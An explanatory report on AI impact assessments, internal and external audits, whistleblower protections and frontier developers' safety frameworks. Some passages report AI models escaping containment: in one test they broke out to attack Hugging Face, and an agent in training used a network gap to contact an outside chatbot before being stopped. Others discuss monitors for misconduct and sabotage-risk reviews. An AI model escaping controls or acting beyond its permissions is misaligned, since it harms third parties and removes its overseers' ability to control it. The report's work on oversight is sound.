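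Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. For systems at Level II or above, an outside expert also checks the answers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer begins by confirming the impact level and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The department chooses the reviewer. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, but does not have to publish its response to the review.

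The 2024 draft would also have required departments to record complaints and when staff overrule the system, and to report to the Secretariat before launch. But it dropped the directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance, which referred to the Treasury Board's general powers over departments.

### A hiring system at Level I

One of the published assessments covers a system much like the one in the hiring case. The Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, planned to use software from a company called Knockri to score recorded interviews with about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, released in February 2024, list the points for each answer. The project had a raw score of 33, and its mitigation score of 37 reduced the final score to 28. This placed the project at Level I, "little to no impact", so the rules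 at the time required no peer review, notice to candidates or special approval.

The maximum scores in the earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* were 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The raw score was therefore 26.2%, just inside Level II, and the discount lowered it to 22%. The discount required 36.8 mitigation points and the Secretariat had 37, so with one point fewer it would not have received the discount.

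At least one of those points is doubtful. The Secretariat claimed a point for removing identifying details from personal information, but it described keeping the information for five years and then deleting it. It claimed another for having done a privacy impact assessment, but it expected to finish that assessment in April, two months after it released the results. Losing either point would have moved the project to Level II and brought in an outside reviewer, who would have started by checking these answers.

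Some of the risk answers are no better. The Secretariat answered "no" when asked whether the system would use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates' voices. It also said the system would not create or worsen barriers for people with disabilities. Yet the Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*, published for the same project, lists nine risks, including inaccurate scores, limited redress for candidates and bias against people with disabilities.

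The project had more safeguards than its score required. Candidates could choose a human interviewer and received an explanation in advance, and a personnel adviser reviewed their results. The Secretariat also planned to compare the software's scores with human ratings and across demographic groups, where technically feasible. Until it made those comparisons, its evidence that the software treated groups equally came from Knockri.

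Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) was stricter in assessing its own system, which seems less sensitive: an assistant that looks up pay rules for staff working through a backlog of pay cases. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, PSPC said the assistant would make assessments requiring judgement or discretion, which added four points. The Secretariat had answered "no" to the same question about software that scores interviews. PSPC also reported a moderate impact on health and well-being because staff would enjoy their work more, so a benefit raised the risk score. The assistant was rated Level II, one level above the interview software.

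### What the published record can and cannot show

Three or four forms are too few to show how departments usually behave, and there is little wider evidence. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of nearly 300 uses of AI and automation in the Canadian government, far more than the number of assessments on the government's website. Part of the gap is legitimate, since the directive covers only decisions about clients and exempts many older systems. Scores are also difficult to compare over time because the Secretariat has revised the questions and the scoring, the World Privacy Forum (2024) found. The team in charge called the assessment a work in progress. The current version gives consultation 10 of the 77 mitigation points, up from 2 of 46.

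It is even harder to learn whether assessments stop bad projects. A department must publish its assessment before it puts a system into use, so if it abandons the project after a poor result, it does not have to publish anything. The public record therefore consists almost entirely of projects that departments wanted to go ahead with. An assessment might also improve a design without the record showing it, because the final version describes the system as built. To measure these effects, researchers would need the first version of each assessment, from the start of the design phase, as well as the last.

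Older research on privacy assessments suggests why some are more thorough than others. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how two US departments, following the same law, assessed plans to put radio-frequency chips in travel documents. The State Department produced a cursory document, and the Department of Homeland Security a much more thorough one. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and a degree of independence. Two cases are limited evidence, but the quality of the answers on the Canadian forms also depended heavily on who filled them in.

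### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Public bodies must do one, and so must private companies that provide public services, such as education or health care. Other companies must do one only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt.

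A city council that buys the CV-screening product must therefore assess it, but an ordinary private employer does not have to, even though the Act classes the product as high-risk in both cases. A bank must assess the system it uses to score borrowers but not the one it uses to score job applicants.

The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider. The deployer then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office. It does not need the authority's approval before using the system, and Article 27 does not oblige it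 to consult the people affected. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty, along with the rest, to December 2027.

In the meantime, private employers must still carry out some assessments under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It requires an organisation to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and automated scoring of job applicants will usually qualify. This data protection impact assessment covers the purpose of the processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks and the safeguards. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts, which is a stronger check than anything in Article 27. But the employer need not publish the assessment, so a rejected applicant will probably never see it. If an organisation must do both assessments, the one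 under the AI Act supplements the data protection assessment.

Organisations that want a method, whether or not a law applies to them, can use ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard. It gives guidance on when to carry out an assessment, who should do it and approve it, and how to document the system, its data, the people affected and the foreseeable benefits and harms. It sets no scores or pass marks, so two companies could follow it closely and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

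### Who decides what counts as an impact

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst examined how companies are likely to respond if the law requires them to assess their AI systems. Lawmakers have to leave companies considerable discretion, because only the people building a system know enough to assess it. Selbst expects the desire for profit and fear of lawsuits to influence how companies use it. For instance, a company's lawyers will not want a document that describes a risk the company then decided to accept. He doubts that assessments will soon achieve their main purpose, which is to make companies deal with harms early. He still favours requiring them, because even imperfect compliance produces records that regulators can learn from, and because the habit of doing assessments may gradually change how engineers work.

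The Knockri assessment supports both parts of his argument. The Secretariat had no profit to protect but still produced an optimistic document, so the problem extends beyond companies to anyone who wants a project to go ahead. The record was useful, though, because anyone who reads the answers can see which ones look wrong and how much depended on them.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss, Watkins, Singh and Elish distinguish between harms, which people experience, and impacts, which are the measures assessors use to stand in for harms. Whoever chooses those measures largely decides which harms the organisation will have to answer for. In the Knockri form, for example, the Secretariat rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", partly because the number of job openings would stay the same whatever method it used to choose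 candidates. That is true for applicants as a group, but someone whom the software wrongly marks down can miss out on a job.

Data & Society, where several of these researchers worked, warns that a regulator that deals only with developers may come to depend on them to define and measure impacts. It also doubts that closed questionnaires can reveal new kinds of harm. It proposes a government agency that would require consultation with the people affected, have the power to make developers fix harmful designs, and publish part of the documentation.

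Defenders of questionnaires can reply that without some fixed measures, nobody could compare two systems or say that one had failed. Canada's scoring is crude, but it let an outsider recalculate the Secretariat's result, which would be impossible with a free-form essay. The criticism is therefore a better argument for giving more people a say in the questions than for dropping the scores. Even then, a department can consult widely and ignore what it hears, since it gets credit on the form just for consulting.

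### Assessments instead of audits

The software trade group BSA wants the law to require impact assessments but not, for now, outside audits. Its 2023 *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* argued that both developers and deployers should assess high-risk uses. BSA considered outside audits premature because there were too few standards to audit against and no professional body to discipline auditors, so companies could shop around for a lenient auditor. It also objected that auditors would need access to trade secrets and personal data. BSA cited a report that found assessments more practical because they do not rely on technical standards. Workday, a BSA member that sells hiring software, co-published that report.

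BSA raised a serious concern in 2023 that companies could shop around for lenient auditors, but a company that assesses itself can be lenient without shopping around. Impact assessments also lack standards, as audits do. Ashley Casovan, who worked on Canada's directive, told members of parliament that departments had looked for the standard they were supposed to meet and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. Without a standard, the Secretariat and PSPC could answer the same question in opposite ways and both comply.

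BSA also wants assessments to be confidential. Companies would certify for themselves that they had done one and show it to a regulator only on request. BSA argues that people look less hard for problems when they know outsiders will read the result. This is plausible, and Selbst's point about lawyers supports it, but the Canadian case is some evidence against it. The Secretariat published two documents about Knockri, and one listed nine risks while the other found almost none. Since both were published, publication cannot explain the difference, which probably came from the questions and the people answering them.

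Confidentiality also has a drawback that BSA does not address. Regulators would normally ask for an assessment only once they had some reason to investigate. Complaints often provide that reason, but an applicant who does not know that software scored her CV is unlikely to complain.

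## Internal audits and controls

Knockri did not yet have a finished privacy assessment, and anyone inside the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could have discovered this by asking to see it. Internal auditors are responsible for asking such questions, and they can read drafts, test logs and emails that an organisation would probably refuse to show an outsider. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues point out that outside auditors often see only a system's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Outside audits also tend to come after launch, when the system has already affected people.

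Suppose the CV-screening vendor built two versions of its product. The first scored men and women about equally but cost twice as much to run, so the vendor dropped it and sold the second. An outsider who tests the product on sale can find the gap between men's and women's scores, but only someone with access to the company's records can find out that the vendor rejected a fairer version. Only an audit before the sale could have changed that decision.

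Models at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can do harm before release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), so an audit of OpenAI's products would have missed it.

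### An audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit that runs alongside a product's development. They named it SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The vendor could apply it to the CV-screening product as follows.

In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles the company has promised to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which examines many of the same issues as the assessments that governments require. They do little work on the software itself at this stage.

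During mapping, the auditors establish who decided what. They interview engineers and managers, draw up a stakeholder map and a diagram of the system, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the vendor, the list might include "marks down applicants with career breaks" and "recruiters treat the score as final".

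Next, the auditors collect the documents that the product team should already have written and tick them off on a checklist. The two most important are the model card, which describes how the team built the model and how well it works for different groups of people, and the datasheet, which describes where the data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write it.

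The auditors use the list of possible failures to decide what to test first. They might submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year break in employment. This stage produces the test results and a risk chart that rates each failure by its likelihood and severity.

During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems. They put all the documents in a design history file, an idea from medical device regulation, and write a summary report based on it. The paper illustrates the possible outcomes with two invented clients. The company could go ahead with a photo booth that detects smiles after retraining it on more varied faces, but might delay or cancel a tool that screens families for child abuse.

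Because both clients are fictional, the paper cannot show that the method works under pressure. It also does not settle how large a difference between groups is acceptable. An auditor who finds that 40% of men and 37% of women pass the first stage still needs someone to decide whether that difference is a failure.

Later work has mostly added to the method. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires internal audits at planned intervals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) extends auditing from a single product to the whole company. It distinguishes three kinds of audit: of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance, meaning who can approve or stop a release. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but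 it requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer. They might reveal that nobody had the authority to withhold a model that can help to build a weapon, but they would not reveal that the model has this ability.

### Three lines

Large companies often divide this work using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line builds and runs the product and handles its everyday risks. The second line sets limits, advises the first and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors. Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), arguing that it could expose risks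 that no team is covering and help boards supervise managers.

The table applies it to the vendor and to OpenAI, using the roles named in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

| Line | CV-screening vendor | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First: build and run | Engineers and product managers | Research and product teams |
| Second: set limits and challenge | Legal, privacy and fairness staff | Safety, preparedness, security and compliance leaders, and the Safety Advisory Group |
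| Third: audit and report to the board | An internal auditor, if the vendor has one | No separate internal audit team named |

OpenAI's framework provides for board oversight and a yearly assessment of the framework itself. But its legal department considers what that assessment should take into account and oversees any updates, so a second-line team is helping to check rules that it also maintains. Gomez and colleagues found the same gap across the industry in 2025. Developers hired outside specialists to test particular models and obtained security certificates, but there was little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models now requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets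 them decide who does the checking.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in January 2023, describes the work without prescribing the three lines. Of its four functions, "govern" covers policies and roles, "map" covers a system's context and risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers how to respond to the results, including whether to proceed at all. Most of this is work for the first two lines, but "measure" also calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both. A company can therefore follow the framework without using outside assessors. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI describes its own approach only as "informed by" it and other standards.

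### How frontier developers review a model

In a safety framework, a frontier AI developer publicly states which dangerous abilities it tests for, which safeguards it will add at each level of ability, and who makes these decisions. OpenAI has two such frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy Californian and EU law, and the older *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

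The newer framework sorts models into three tiers in each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and similar weapons; and loss of human control. A model in the top cyber tier, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first runs tests that indicate whether a model might have reached a new tier, then considers further evidence such as attacks by human experts. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. It then judges the risk that remains after safeguards and records why that risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI puts the results in a model report, which it considers updating at least every six months for its most capable models.

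OpenAI's framework defines severe harm with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but gives no number for an acceptable probability of that harm. An internal auditor could check that OpenAI followed every step, but would have little basis for saying the company reached the wrong answer.

Safety cases could narrow that gap. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, then describe the barriers meant to stop it, the attempts to break them and what would happen if one failed. An auditor could question each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement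 learning, which trains a model through trial and feedback. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, connects these documents to decisions. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and release to customers, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not yet rely on a model's good behaviour during research, so it trains models without internet access and monitors everything they do. Before staff use a model in their daily work, where it has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, OpenAI tests whether it evades security limits and how easily monitors can detect misconduct. Release to customers requires more tests, and outside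 testers examine the most capable models.

Limited internal use before release can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's staff exposed new kinds of failure in an unreleased model. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added safeguards before letting staff use the model again.

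Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board. Employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to that officer, or to board members if the report was about the officer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. The decision was cautious, but Anthropic had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself.

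### Why findings do not always stop a release

Internal auditors depend on the company for their pay and promotion. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior management can capture the auditors, who then serve the managers they should be checking. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Two of Raji's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its security rules.

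A similar dispute arose at OpenAI in 2026. Three former employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said the company had used pretexts to fire them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, since safety staff handle confidential material every day and a company can have a genuine reason to dismiss one of them. The firings may affect colleagues whichever side is right. The researchers said safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

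Commercial deadlines are another obstacle. Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audits itself once a year would release about three models between audits. Safety controls also use computing power that could go to products. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Boeing, which helped certify its own 737 MAX, is often cited as an example of the harm such pressure can do.

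Even a clear finding may only be advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Leadership can also change the criteria. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company says it made its requirements stricter, and in September *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. But leadership could have relaxed the requirements instead, and internal auditors would then have had to apply the weaker rules.

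### Boards and the power to halt

A board can protect auditors from managers if the auditors report to it directly and it controls their appointment and dismissal. It also needs the power to act on what they find. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit foundation's board can require safeguards and halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and often asked for more information. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls it limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its job. The testimony does show that the committee has used its power. The White House accord of September 2026 includes board reviews, so other developers will need committees with similar powers.

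Stopping a running model requires technical controls as well as authority. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. This system would have helped in September only after someone had decided to stop the model, and most of the delay came after a person had begun investigating.

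### Whistleblowers

If managers and the board ignore a finding, an employee may have to take it outside the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

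California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly closes this gap. It lets frontier developers design their own safety practices but gives the government ways to verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) examines this approach. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken the law. The employee can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief their directors every quarter. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) had recommended such protection as a light-touch way to get the government vital information about risks.

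The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on another team who sees a colleague falsify a test must rely on ordinary whistleblower law, and so must anyone at the CV-screening vendor who discovers that its product marks down women. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

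There is little evidence yet of how well these protections work. Illinois's SB 315, one of the laws that SB 53 inspired, takes effect only in January 2027. In October 2026, ten months after SB 53 came into force, 20 House Democrats were still appealing directly to OpenAI to protect its whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of employees' reports, which should give the first official figures on how many people have used the law.

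## How an external audit is done, and how much assurance it gives

An external auditor looks for problems systematically, whereas whistleblowing depends on somebody inside the company noticing a problem and being willing to risk their job to reveal it. But the auditor can examine only what the company has agreed to show.

### From contract to report

Suppose the CV-screening vendor hires an outside firm because a large customer wants proof that the product treats men and women alike. The contract specifies which version of the product and which kinds of job the audit covers, how long the auditor has, and what it may publish. Audits of frontier AI have few standard terms. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts case by case, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), the most detailed proposal so far for how such audits should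 work. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems.

The auditor next sets the criteria, such as a rule that the pass rates of equally qualified men and women may differ by at most two percentage points. Brundage and colleagues suggest registering the questions, measures and pass marks before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. They also want the auditor, not the company, to choose the methods.

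The auditor then tests the system, and might submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and find no pair with a large gap in scores. A rare fault could still go undetected. If a fault affects a share *p* of CVs, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. At that rate, a vendor that scores a million CVs a year would mis-score 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test CVs resemble real ones.

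Tests also reveal little about how the vendor runs its business, so the auditor reads records and interviews staff. An engineer may say that the company checks every update for bias, while the release log lists three updates with no check.

The vendor sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors, for example if the auditor tested a setting that no customer uses. This stage can easily turn into bargaining over the conclusions, so Brundage and colleagues would limit it to fixed points in the process, record the vendor's objections, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. If a vendor refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

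The final report should state the scope, what the auditor left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. Under the same proposal, the board gets the full text and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that each company in a supply chain should receive the findings about its own system and duties, but not another company's secrets. The employer could then learn how the laboratory's model performs in hiring without learning how the laboratory built it.

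### Model, application or organisation

An auditor can examine a model, an application built on it, or the organisation behind either. In the hiring case, a model audit might test whether the laboratory's language model describes men and women differently. An application audit would test the scores the vendor's product gives. An audit of the vendor as an organisation would examine who checks updates and who can stop a release. These audits can reach different conclusions, since a vendor that never checks anything can still produce a fair product by chance.

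Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover the whole company, because much of the risk comes from internal systems and decisions that tests of a single model would not reveal. They also argue that an audit of a company that uses another company's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model. This goes too far for the customer's question about pass rates, because testing the finished product is enough to answer it, whatever the model contains, at least until the laboratory changes the model.

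The auditor must also decide whether to check the company's claims or judge the company by an outside standard. Goodman's report for NTIA and Brundage and colleagues call for both, but both are difficult at the frontier. Developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to check, and there are no generally accepted detailed criteria. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and claims, with independent methods and extra expertise as further benefits. An auditor who only confirms claims lets the company decide which questions matter.

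### Degrees of access

What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what it can see.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The same product as any customer | That a failure exists, if one turns up; finding none proves much less |
| Special versions | Unreleased versions, or versions without safety filters | What the model could do if its safeguards failed, and how much depends on them |
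| Model internals | In part, the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it gives to possible words; in full, its parameters and internal activity | Whether there are signs of behaviour that the answers alone do not reveal |
| Internal records and staff | Training data, source code, logs, minutes and interviews | Whether the company does what it says it does, and how it makes decisions |

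Most outside evaluators get little more access than customers do. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that limited access to models, limited information and little time make evaluations less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

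Developers limit evaluators' access to protect trade secrets, and also because a copy of a model's parameters is valuable to thieves. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, worked with 39 experts to match types of access with the security risks they create. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, since a developer that sees the questions could train its model on them, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Secure hardware might let an evaluator test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

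### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The researchers' cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What it requires | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
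|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Interface access to several versions of one system, control of its safety filters, some internal information | Most of what the company says | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
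| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

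An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor would also have accounted for the company's computing power, so it could say that the company had carried out no large secret training runs.

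The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the first two levels can catch carelessness, but a company that tries to deceive them may well succeed. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Both recommendations therefore rely on developers being broadly honest. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody can assume honesty, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

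### How a sound audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An external audit may cover only one of a developer's AI systems. A frontier developer may also run research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The report and the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR stated this limit in a footnote, but a customer who heard only that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" could easily miss it.

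The second error comes from changes after the audit. The company may replace the model, or keep it and change its instructions, filters, tools or monitoring. In the hiring case, the vendor could pass its audit in March, switch to a cheaper language model in April, and keep showing customers the March report.

Third, a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when other software splits a task into steps that look harmless. Fourth, an auditor may find that a company protects its public service well while the computers that store the model's parameters are easy to break into. A thief who copies the parameters can then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

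To deal with outdated findings, Brundage and colleagues propose listing the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and withdrawing or downgrading the conclusion when one of them changes. Slow-moving matters such as governance might need a review once or twice a year, a new release would trigger another, and software would watch for daily changes. But developers update their products constantly, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

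### Current practice

Brundage and colleagues also reviewed how outside assessment of frontier AI worked in December 2025. They found that public reporting was sparse and that assessors mostly had access only to the public interface. Rigour varied widely, and standards were only beginning to emerge. Assessors took one-off snapshots instead of monitoring systems over time, and they usually examined the model, seldom the organisation. Participation was voluntary, so evaluators depended on developers' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience where there was no published evidence, which makes parts of the review hard to check.

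Some of the obstacles they describe are mundane. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes they get only days. Developers limit how many questions an evaluator can send per minute, update models in the middle of a test, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. An evaluator may then publish a score for one version of a model when part of the test ran on another.

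Company documents also show that outsiders do only a minority of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that developers had carried out 68% of them internally. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

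Procedures for more ordinary systems are at an early stage too. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric that grades both the development process and its results, and a template for the report. They tried it on two tools, one that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it.

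The researchers concluded that the procedure was usable in both settings and found problems specific to each system. But they were testing their own procedure, and two systems are too few to show whether other auditors would reach the same findings. They call for larger and longer studies. The procedure has the clear advantage of including users, such as recruiters, who may know of problems that no test of the software would reveal.

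### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done some of the most detailed public reviews of a frontier developer. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of the report, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the review would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

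METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its report and answered other points directly, so the review improved the report before publication. Anthropic's team wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, but did not endorse every concern.

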